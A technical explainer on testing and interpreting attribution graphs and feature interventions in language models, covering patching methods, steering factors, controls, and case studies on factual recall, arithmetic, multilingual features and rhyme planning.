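The library's third option, direct-effects patching, isolates the edges. It holds the MLP outputs fixed at every layer, except for the change being tested, so an effect can't pass through an intermediate feature.

The choice of method matters a lot even in the Lyon graph. If a researcher sets "France" to 0 with direct-effects patching, the logit for "Paris" loses only the direct contribution and falls from 5.0 to 4.0. If "say Paris" is also allowed to change, the logit falls to 1.6 or, with the higher threshold of 2.5, to 0. A report that "suppressing France lowered the logit" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the method and the intermediate activation.

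### Choosing the layer range

The range of layers matters most for cross-layer features. An edge in a CLT graph combines what the source feature writes at several layers, so changing what it writes at only one layer tests only part of the edge. Groups of features make this harder because their members may start in different layers and write to different ones. But a longer range clamps more of the MLPs whose response the researcher wants to observe, and a range that extends to the last layer clamps every MLP from the start of the range onwards.

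Ameisen and colleagues used the range to test their graph for the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through the groups "say \_A", "say DA\_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. The researchers started the range at layer 1 and moved its end to successively later layers. If the graph is right, the effect on "DAG" should level off before layer 13, because by then the "Analytics" features have written most of what the later groups read. The effect should then shrink as the range covers those groups and stops them from responding.

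A full curve of this kind is much better evidence than the effect at one chosen layer, because it can contradict the graph in several ways. For example, if the curve kept rising after layer 13, that would suggest the features also act by some other route.

### Which results are informative

Some interventions are almost certain to match the graph. When attention is frozen, the direct connection between two features is linear, so changing the source feature must change the target's input by about the amount on the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say this result is guaranteed if the intervention's layer range ends at the target's layer, and nearly guaranteed otherwise.

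Researchers read the target feature's new activation by applying the transcoder's encoder to the changed residual stream. A fall in "say Paris" from 5 to 2 therefore shows that the transcoder responds to the missing "France" vector, but it doesn't yet show that the model's own MLP now writes less of whatever promotes "Paris".

The informative effects are at least two steps from the suppressed feature. If a graph has a chain from A to B to C to a token, suppressing A weakens B almost automatically, so the test is whether C and the token's logit also fall. In the Lyon graph, the fall in "say Paris" is nearly automatic, but a fall in the logit to about 1.6 would be evidence that the original MLPs do something similar to the transcoder. A fall only to 4.0 would suggest that they don't, because the direct edge alone could account for it.

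Effects that don't occur can be equally informative. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph has two parallel paths, one from the name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot and the other group changed much less. An intervention that disrupted the model generally would probably have weakened both groups.

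The same team also tested addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a more specific result. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into these numbers. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but weaker evidence for the exact account of how the digits combine.

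Testing each link in a long chain separately isn't enough to show that the first feature affects the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, so A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Suppose A contributes 2 to B, and B passes on everything it receives to C, but A also contributes −2 directly to C. Removing A lowers B by 2, and removing B lowers C, but removing A leaves C unchanged because its two effects cancel.

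The researcher should therefore change A and measure C. To check that the effect passes through B, they can repeat the experiment while holding B at its original value. In the Lyon graph, this means setting "France" to 0 and "say Paris" to 5, which takes two entries in the list of changes in circuit-tracer. The logit should then fall by only 1.0. If it still falls to 1.6, "France" must be acting through something else.

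### A check across all features

Most published interventions test a few groups of features that someone has already picked as interesting. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on their 18-layer research model. On 20 prompts, they set each feature in the graph to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They then compared these changes with each feature's influence on the later features, calculated over all paths in the graph.

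The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.72. In the three prompts for which the team showed individual results, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect. A user can therefore expect strong connections in a graph to correspond to real ones fairly often, at least in this model.

But 0.72 is less impressive than it seems. The researchers changed each feature's output over its own layer and the next two, so many of the pairs they measured are close together, and agreement for those is nearly automatic. The correlation for longer chains could be lower. They also compared absolute values, because influence has no sign, so a feature that suppressed its target would count as a success even if the graph showed it promoting the target. On the other hand, cross-layer features also write to layers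 beyond this range, and the intervention left that part of their output unchanged, which may have lowered the correlation.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the predicted *sizes* are right. Predictions get much worse over many layers, as a later section describes.

### When the steering factor is too large

Setting a feature to 0 often has little effect on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues used a factor of −1 for most of their tests on the research model and describe their choices as somewhat ad hoc. In the acronym example, suppressing "say \_A" at −1 changed the logit only slightly, and they had to use −5 to see a clear effect. When they added a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation.

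They suspect that their features play the expected roles but that the experiments capture only part of the mechanism. One possible reason is that intervening on a limited range of layers leaves out what a cross-layer feature writes to later ones. The transcoder may also have split one concept among many features, so changing a few leaves the rest in place. For example, "say \_A" contained one feature, whereas "say D\_" contained six. The errors may also carry some of the information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a Gemma-2-2B circuit for matching verbs to subjects, built with sparse autoencoders. Removing the error nodes completely destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers brought it back. If transcoder errors are similar, suppressing every "France" feature could leave much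 of the information about France untouched.

These are good reasons to expect a weak effect at 0, but they don't make a strong effect at −4 easy to interpret. A feature's activation is never negative, so any factor below 0 puts the model in a state that the feature itself could never produce. The Lyon graph shows what can go wrong:

| Factor on "France" | Input to "say Paris" | "Paris" logit if the threshold is 1 | "Paris" logit if the threshold is 2.5 |
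|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −4 | −10 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

At 0, the experiment distinguishes the two thresholds. At −1 and −4 it doesn't, because "say Paris" is off with either threshold. Going from −1 to −4 lowers the logit by another 3.0, all through the direct edge. The result at −4 alone would therefore show a large effect but give almost no information about the intermediate step.

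*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that if two methods both remove a component completely and one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the component's absence. By the same reasoning, any effect that a factor of −4 has beyond that of a factor of 0 isn't evidence that the model needed the feature. It may still be evidence for a weaker claim about what the feature's direction can do.

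The best solution is to report results for a series of factors, starting with small changes. If the answer shifts gradually in the expected direction as the factor falls from 1 to 0 and below, a large factor probably just amplifies a real effect. If nothing happens until −4 and the output then becomes incoherent, the experiment provides little evidence about the graph.

### Searching for an effect, and changing groups

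For each group they suppressed in the acronym graph, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that gave the largest drop in the logit. This is a reasonable way to show what a group can do, but it exaggerates the typical effect. If an irrelevant feature had random, independent effects at 15 possible end layers, the largest would on average be about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Effects at neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but not zero. Searching over steering factors as well makes the problem worse. For instance, Birardi and Paulo's success rate for swapping state capitals was more than twice as high with a search as with fixed settings.

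Changing a whole group of features at once can show that the group matters without showing that each member belongs in it, since one feature may be responsible for the whole effect. Jacopin's rhyme experiment, where the result depended heavily on a single feature, suggests that this can happen.

However, testing features one at a time can miss real causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* shows that removing one cause reveals nothing if another is sufficient by itself. If either of two "France" features could keep the answer at "Paris", removing just one would barely affect the prediction, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Inactive features may also become active and compensate for the change. It therefore helps to test the group first, then each feature alone, and then the group with one feature left out at a time. If leaving a feature out never changes the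 result, it probably doesn't belong in the group.

### Control features

Almost any large enough disturbance can make a model give the wrong answer. To show that a labelled group of features has a special role, the researcher has to compare the effect of changing it with the effect of changing other features.

Random features are the simplest control. In Birardi and Paulo's swap tests, they occasionally redirected the answer to questions about company founders, so they can't be assumed to have no effect. How they are drawn also matters, because nearly all of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt, and multiplying an activation of zero by −4 still gives zero. Changing features drawn from the whole transcoder would therefore usually have no effect, which would make the labelled features look better than they should.

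A fairer control uses features that are active on the same prompt, at the same positions and in similar layers. They should also change the MLP outputs by a similar amount, measured as the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector. A control for a group should have the same number of features. If the researcher searched for the best range and factor for the labelled group, they should do the same search for the control. The strictest control uses matched features that have little influence in the graph. If changing them affects the answer just as much, the influence values are not a good guide to which features matter.

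A second prompt can also serve as a control, because Hanna and colleagues let users intervene on any input without first making a graph for it. A "France" feature may well be active in "My flight to Lyon was two hours", but the next word hardly depends on it. If suppressing "France" also ruins this prediction, the intervention is probably too disruptive to show much about capitals.

The choice of output measure can also help rule out general damage to the model. Such damage could lower the probability of "Paris", but it is much less likely to make the model switch to "Madrid" when the researcher replaces "France" features with "Spain" features, particularly if other kinds of prediction stay the same. The Dallas experiments in the next section are of this type.

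### Judging a published intervention

- Did the researchers report several steering factors, and does the effect appear at 0 or only at extreme values?
- Which kind of patching did they use, and did they choose the layer range before they saw the results?
- Is the effect they measured at least two steps from the feature they changed?
- Did the parts of the graph that should have stayed the same actually do so?
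- If they changed a group, did they also test its members separately?
- Did matched control features get the same factor, the same range and the same search?
- Did the answer change to the one they expected, or did the original answer just become less likely?
- On how many prompts did they try the intervention, and did they report the failures?

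## What the steps to one next token look like in small models

Hanna and colleagues published both a graph and an intervention for Gemma-2-2B on the Dallas prompt, so a reader can follow the steps in the graph and then see how well the intervention supports them.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

The graph is for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Counting the marker that starts every text as position 0, "capital" is at position 4, "state" at 7, "Dallas" at 9 and "is" at 10. Most of the features that Hanna and colleagues pinned belong to five groups:

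| Group | Position | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

At the bottom of the graph, the words "capital" and "state" activate features for those words. At "Dallas", a Texas feature is active as early as layer 4. The diagram has no group for Dallas itself, so the step from city to state goes straight from the token to the Texas features. The six Texas features are probably not six separate steps, because Neuronpedia lists Hanna and colleagues' graph under the Gemma Scope PLTs, which often produce chains of similar features.

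Three more features at "is" have no group. One of them, feature 15589 in layer 20, is also in the Texas group at "Dallas", so information about Texas has evidently reached the last position. The feature's activation at "Dallas" can't have caused its activation at "is", because both read the residual stream at the same layer. Attention heads must have moved the information before that point, probably from Texas features in earlier layers. At the last position, this information and the "say a capital city" features together favour "Austin".

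Gemma-2-2B also has the direct paths from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues reported in their joint account of August 2025. Along these paths, attention heads copy information from "Dallas" that favours "Austin" without first activating a Texas feature. This may be because the two cities often appear together in the training data.

### Swapping Texas for California

To test the Texas step, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The original value was presumably the one from the Oakland prompt, since the California features would have been inactive or nearly so on the Dallas prompt. They used constrained patching on layers 16–21, which they considered late enough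 for all the changed features to have an effect.

The paper isn't consistent about the prompt. Its text and caption have "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading of the plot with the probabilities is "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The numbers therefore belong to the second wording:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 0.441 | 0.087 |
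| "Sacramento" | not in top five | 0.303 |
| "San" | not in top five | 0.112 |
| "not" | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| "the" | 0.053 | 0.041 |

Anyone repeating the experiment with the second wording would change features at the wrong word if they copied positions from the published graph, because "Dallas" is at position 6 in that wording and "capital" is at position 9. The features may differ too, since the experiment, according to the paper, used the larger set of CLTs, not the PLTs listed on Neuronpedia.

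The result is good evidence that Gemma-2-2B has a representation of the state that can steer the answer. "Sacramento" becomes the most likely token, while "not" keeps exactly the same probability, which would be surprising if the intervention had damaged the model generally. The rise of "Sacramento" is much more informative than the fall of "Austin". In three of the four kinds of question that Birardi and Paulo tested on the same model, random features lowered the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but rarely produced the intended new answer.

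But the swap doesn't show that the model has to go through Texas to reach Austin. "Austin" is still the third most likely token after the swap, which is consistent with a direct route from Dallas, though it could also mean the Texas group was incomplete. Such a strong intervention might also override a shortcut the model normally uses. Since the researchers report only the combined change, we can't tell how much of the effect came from removing Texas and how much from adding California. Setting the Texas features to 0 without adding anything would be a better test of how much the prediction depends on them.

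### Does the middle step matter on other questions?

Birardi and Paulo provide a broader test. For each question, they had groups of features for the thing named in the prompt, the intermediate step and the answer, and they tried swapping each group separately. With the original strength setting, these swaps produced the new answer in the following share of cases:

| Question | Thing in the prompt | Intermediate step | Answer |
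|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state, from a city | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% |
| Author of a book, from a character | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| Founder of a company, from a product | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| First name of a painter, from a painting | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

The books are the most convincing case, because swapping the book features redirected the predicted author far more often than swapping the author features did. For capitals, the state features were also the most effective single group to swap, but swapping the state and capital features together worked better, with a success rate of 43.6%. Adding the city features lowered the rate to 31.5%. The researchers suggest that the city features represent the model's input rather than the output it should produce.

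The painting results are too weak to support a two-step account, but they don't rule out the intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B, because the painter's name already contains the first name and so the two groups overlap. Some groups also represented something other than their label. When the researchers tried to redirect a question about Windows to Oculus using only the "company" features, the model's most likely next word was "Rift", the name of the Oculus headset, and the founder's first name, "Palmer", became barely more likely.

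### The same steps in larger models

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar Dallas circuit in a larger open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by tracing its MLP neurons directly instead of using transcoders. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the "Texas" neurons in layers 6 and 21, the "say a capital" neurons in layers 17 to 23, and the "say Austin" neurons in the last two of the model's 32 layers.

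Suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name capitals of other states. Of the six interventions, only steering the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. The researchers also steered a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, using factors from 0 to 2, and in most cases could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These factors are far gentler than −4 and never flip the activation's sign, so the result is easier to interpret than those of most steering experiments. The grouping is less certain, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and already knew from the work on Claude which groups to expect.

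Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same two kinds of route for the Dallas prompt, one through Texas and one directly to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, while "say a capital" was largely unaffected. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Swapping in California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", as in Gemma. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features don't fit the rest of the circuit as well.

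On this question, the small model's mechanism looks much like the large one's, perhaps partly because the question is so easy. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues that the ability to plan ahead develops as models get larger.

### Two paths to "basketball"

The Dallas graph has a clear chain, but some predictions depend mainly on parallel paths. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65% probability.

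One path narrows the answer to a sport. It starts at "plays" and "sport" and activates "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The second path determines which sport. It starts at the name and activates basketball features, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The interventions in the previous section support this separation. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the second path also had a large effect on the answer.

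By layer 1, the model has begun to combine the parts of the name, with one feature responding to "Michael" and "Jordan" together. The researchers grouped this feature with features for "Michael" and for other celebrities.

Hanna and colleagues made a graph of the Spanish version, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", for Gemma-2-2B. The model continues with "baloncesto". The graph's "basketball" group has features in layers 1, 4, 7 and 21 at "Jordan" and in layers 18 and 21 at the last word, "al". A "sports" group is active only at "al", in layers 19 to 23.

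A separate group of 13 features, labelled "Spanish / non-English text", is also active only at "al". All are in layer 17 or later, and seven are in the last two layers. The model thus seems to work out what to say largely separately from which language to say it in. Turning the language group off made the model continue in English (see the next section).

### How much do languages share?

This separation is better documented in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. Comparing pruned graphs can therefore make two computations look less alike than they are.

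The researchers could change the operation, the word or the language separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, but they had to set the new features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt. Gemma-2-2B also has a published graph for the French version of the prompt, in the joint account by Lindsey and colleagues, which reports no intervention on it.

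To compare Haiku with a smaller model, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and measured what share of the features active on a paragraph or its translation were active on both. In both models, features in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared. The share was higher in Haiku, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. Some of this difference may come from the transcoders, which also differ between the two models.

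The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern from other transcoder studies. It says that a fairly small set of features in the final layers controls the output language and that researchers can switch the language by changing these features. The late position of Gemma's Spanish group fits this well. The survey also calls shared reasoning a fundamental property of the architecture rather than a result of training mostly on English. That seems too strong, at least if it means that English has no special role, because multilingual features in Haiku often have stronger direct connections to English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

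### The usual stages, and ways around them

The graphs for Dallas and Michael Jordan show similar stages of computation. Features in the first few layers respond to words or word fragments. The model then combines information at one position, for example by joining "Michael" and "Jordan" or by adding "Texas" to what it represents at "Dallas". Attention heads move the results to the last position, where features in late layers promote particular tokens.

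Movement between positions is easy to overlook because it appears only as edges. Sometimes the same feature is active at both positions, like the Texas feature in layer 20. The Spanish graph has two such features: a basketball feature in layer 21, active at "Jordan" and "al", and a "play" feature in layer 15, active at "juega" and "al".

The stages overlap across layers. One of Gemma's "say a capital city" features is already active in layer 7, and a Texas feature is still active at "Dallas" in layer 20. The model may still be processing the meaning of a word at one position while it prepares for the answer at another.

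A path can also skip stages. In the 18-layer model's graph, the "Michael Jordan" features and the "sport of" features both have direct edges to the "basketball" logit. It therefore helps to check the direct edges into the answer before treating the longest chain as the explanation.

### Matching a verb to its subject

"The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. Hanna and colleagues show a graph from Gemma-2-2B for this prompt and illustrate it with a feature that seems to be active at the end of plural subjects. The subject here ends at "cabinet", the last word of the prompt, so a feature of this kind could combine the plural "keys" with the end of the phrase at the position where the model predicts the verb. This reading is plausible, but the paper includes no intervention on this graph to test it.

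Arora and colleagues tested the behaviour more thoroughly in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". They ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, then set all but the top group to their average activations. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost the whole difference. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it.

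This test shows that the small group is sufficient and that the model depends on it, which is more than most published graphs establish. But it doesn't show what each neuron does. The two hundred neurons could carry out a sequence of steps, or they could be many weak cues that all favor the same verb.

### Addition as several partial answers

The clearest account of addition comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 18-layer model shows the same structure less cleanly. For "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found a last-digit path that combines "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". The size path combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "the sum is about 92". Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so the two results together are enough to give 95.

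The features that combine two inputs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs such an intermediate step. With attention frozen, each number makes its own contribution to a feature's pre-activation $f$, so for any feature that reads the two numbers directly,

$$f(1+4) + f(2+3) = f(1+3) + f(2+4)$$

Suppose the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then more than twice the threshold, so at least one term on the right must also be above it. This means the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but a later feature can do so by combining several table entries.

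Evidence from open models is less complete. In Patel and colleagues' automatically annotated graphs, fewer than 1% of the groups described a step in the arithmetic. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for the features directly in three open transcoders. Most of the addition features it found were close copies of single MLP neurons, and only these copies had strong effects. Removing their contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is strong evidence that the features matter, but it doesn't show that they form the same paths as in Haiku.

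The same study looked at how a model predicts line breaks. Haiku has features that are most active at particular distances from the start of the line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the study found eight clear features of this kind, seven of which followed the behaviour of a single neuron. Here too, a small open model has units similar to Haiku's, and an analyst may not need a transcoder to find them.

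Two studies that don't use attribution graphs add some detail. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits. This supports a separate path for the last digit, but a circuit for the tens digit isn't the same as a rough estimate of the whole sum. Addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons for each digit. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the sum from each layer. Their accuracy was close to chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was almost perfect from layer 19, so the sum seems to form gradually across layers.

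Even the much smaller GPT-2 appears to combine partial rules. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it should continue with a number above 11. The joint account by Lindsey and colleagues describes a feature that is active only when the year ends in a number close to 11, and that promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the year, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another promotes even numbers when the year is odd, for no obvious reason. An earlier study of the same behaviour gave a somewhat different picture. Some features may be narrow because the transcoder was trained to be sparse.

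Small models seem to handle rhymes in a similar way. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", they use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" as well as dedicated "-ent" features. Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one good rule into pieces.

### When the expected step is missing

Sometimes a graph lacks a step that a reader would expect. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examined a case where a model trained to reason at length proposed the answer 70 and then wrote "Wait", as if it had noticed a mistake. In the graph for "Wait", the largest contributions came from features that promote words of hesitation and features active on the formatting of the prompt, while the 70 made no meaningful contribution.

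These graphs cover only what changed when the base model became a reasoning model. If the base model could already detect a doubtful answer, that step wouldn't appear, so its absence doesn't show that the model wrote "Wait" out of habit.

In an ordinary graph, a missing step may mean that the model used a shortcut, but pruning or an error node can also hide the step. Lindsey and colleagues say that error nodes are often common enough to block the important paths. A user who doesn't find a "Texas" step should check a less pruned graph and the error nodes at "Dallas" before concluding that the model took the direct route.

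All the factual graphs above explain correct answers, although small models often get such questions wrong. Birardi and Paulo could rarely redirect Gemma-2-2B to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. They think this is because the model gives these capitals a low probability even without intervention.

One of their failed swaps suggests how such an error might arise. When they boosted the Kansas features on a question about Vermont, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The features apparently carried the right state but not enough information about its capital. If this also happens without an intervention, the graph of a wrong answer could contain a correct intermediate step. Attributing from the difference between the wrong city's logit and the right one's would help to show where the paths to the two answers diverge.

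## Following a text of several tokens

An attribution graph explains one prediction, so explaining a sentence takes a series of graphs. After each prediction, the user appends the chosen token to the prompt and computes a new graph for the next prediction. If the text already exists, the user can cut it off just before any token of interest and compute a graph for that token.

Suppose a model continues the Lyon prompt with "Paris, in the north of" and then "France". In the graph for "France", features at the original positions have the same activations and inputs as before, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions. The analyst's label for the "France" feature at "Lyon" therefore still applies. That feature can have new outgoing edges, though, and may now contribute to a "say France" feature at "of". Pruning may remove "say Paris" because it now has little influence on the output.

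"Paris" is now an input like any word the user typed, with a token node, features and error nodes of its own. It may activate a second "France" feature at its own position. But token nodes have no incoming edges, so the new graph doesn't show that "Paris" depended on "Lyon". To see that, the analyst has to go back to the first graph, where "Paris" was a logit.

Sampling takes place between the two graphs. After the model calculates its probabilities, a separate procedure picks the most likely token or draws one at random. If "Paris" has a probability of 60% and "located" has 5%, a graph can show what raised each logit, but nothing in the model explains why a particular draw gave "located". Two runs on the same prompt have the same first graph even if their answers differ.

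### Preparing a word in advance

A series of graphs can show whether features that are active early in a sentence affect words that come much later. The best-known case is a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues made one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like". In both, "rabbit" features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording of the line to suit "habit".

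The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. Some of these lines lead up to the injected word ("Upon the meadow's verdant green"), while others hardly do ("who tried to be helpful and green"). The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the rest.

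In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They require two things before they call something planning:

- Forward planning: an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write the words that make the later one fit.

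For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already have an "Austin" representation that later causes it to write "Austin". This isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

Both conditions are causal, so being able to decode the later word from the model's activations isn't enough to meet them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in couplets, between positions where a probe can decode the coming rhyme and positions where replacing the activations changes it. Hanna and Ameisen tested both decoding and replacement on models asked to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. For Qwen3-8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) near 0.6. But when they replaced all the activations at that position with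 those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the Qwen3 models wrote that animal less than 10% of the time.

### "An" before "accountant"

The simplest test of planning involves two words. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 458 descriptions, which Claude 4 Sonnet generated and they filtered by hand, rewriting some. For the 105 descriptions that needed "an", the 14B model chose it more than 80% of the time, whereas the 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a".

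A second test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next word should be "is" because one dog remains. Models from 8B upwards always got this right. Smaller models mostly got it wrong. They could do the subtraction and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", but they evidently didn't use the number early enough to choose the verb.

In graphs for the 14B model, "accountant" features were active at the last word of the prompt and promoted "say an" features. When the researchers set features for the planned word to zero on examples the models had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied those features by five on examples the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change affected "a" much. Boosting random active features didn't help.

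Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly by repeating the experiment with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the features now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through later features. This is good evidence of planning in their sense, though only one word ahead. The experiment also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded.

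The result doesn't hold for every similar task. On the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the few planning features the researchers could find had little effect.

### Rhymes in open models

Couplets require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines written by Qwen3-32B and had each model complete the couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

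The graphs suggest a different method from Haiku's. At the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models have features for the sound of the rhyme, often with separate ones for the vowel and the final consonant. They then begin the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active, and attention heads fetch the rhyme features from the first line. Boosting the "near end of line" features early in the second line made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens sooner.

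To test for forward planning, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at 7 times their original strength. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a fairly strong effect for models that rhyme only moderately well to begin with, although the researchers had searched by hand for suitable multipliers.

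The test for backward planning was stricter. If the model had planned the steered second line around the new rhyme, the words before the rhyme should make that rhyme more likely. The researchers therefore removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both, so the steering had changed the wording but not in a way that prepared for the rhyme.

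On a few couplets, the models showed something closer to Haiku's planned words, such as a "say night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". But even with the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the wording to it.

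The evidence suggests that Haiku plans whole lines and small models don't, but the experiments differ. Haiku's transcoder was cross-layer and had 30 million features, whereas the Qwen3 graphs used per-layer transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues also didn't report the test with the last word removed. Model size isn't the only factor. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". The feature is also active at the line break after the first line, and steering there changes the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme.

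Rhyme may also be unusually easy to study. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) also searched cross-layer transcoders for planning features in code and cooking, but found no distinct groups of them. The paper notes that the models may still plan in these areas in ways that don't break down into such features.

### Steering while the model writes

An intervention can also continue over several tokens. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". While the model generated text, they held the Spanish features from the previous section's graph at −2 times their original value at every position except the start marker. Without the intervention, the model continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". With it, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics".

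The model evidently kept the topic and changed the language, as expected if they have separate features. (Jordan never played for the Celtics, but the normal continuation contains no claim about his team.) But this is one continuation, and a factor of −2 goes well beyond turning the features off. The later words are also weaker evidence than the first ones, because once "for the" is in the text, it is an input to every later prediction and makes more English likely by itself. Stopping the intervention after the first English word would show how much of the rest depends on the Spanish features.

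### How many graphs are practical

A 200-token answer needs 200 graphs. At the one to two minutes per short prompt reported for Qwen3-14B, computing them would take about three to seven hours, and probably more because the text grows with each token. Reading them would take much longer. Birardi and Paulo say that even a short factual prompt routinely gives 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B. At up to two hours per graph, an analyst would need as many as 400 hours. Reusing labels from earlier positions would save some of this time, but hardly enough. The later graphs would also be less complete, because a text of this length has far more features than circuit-tracer's default limit allows.

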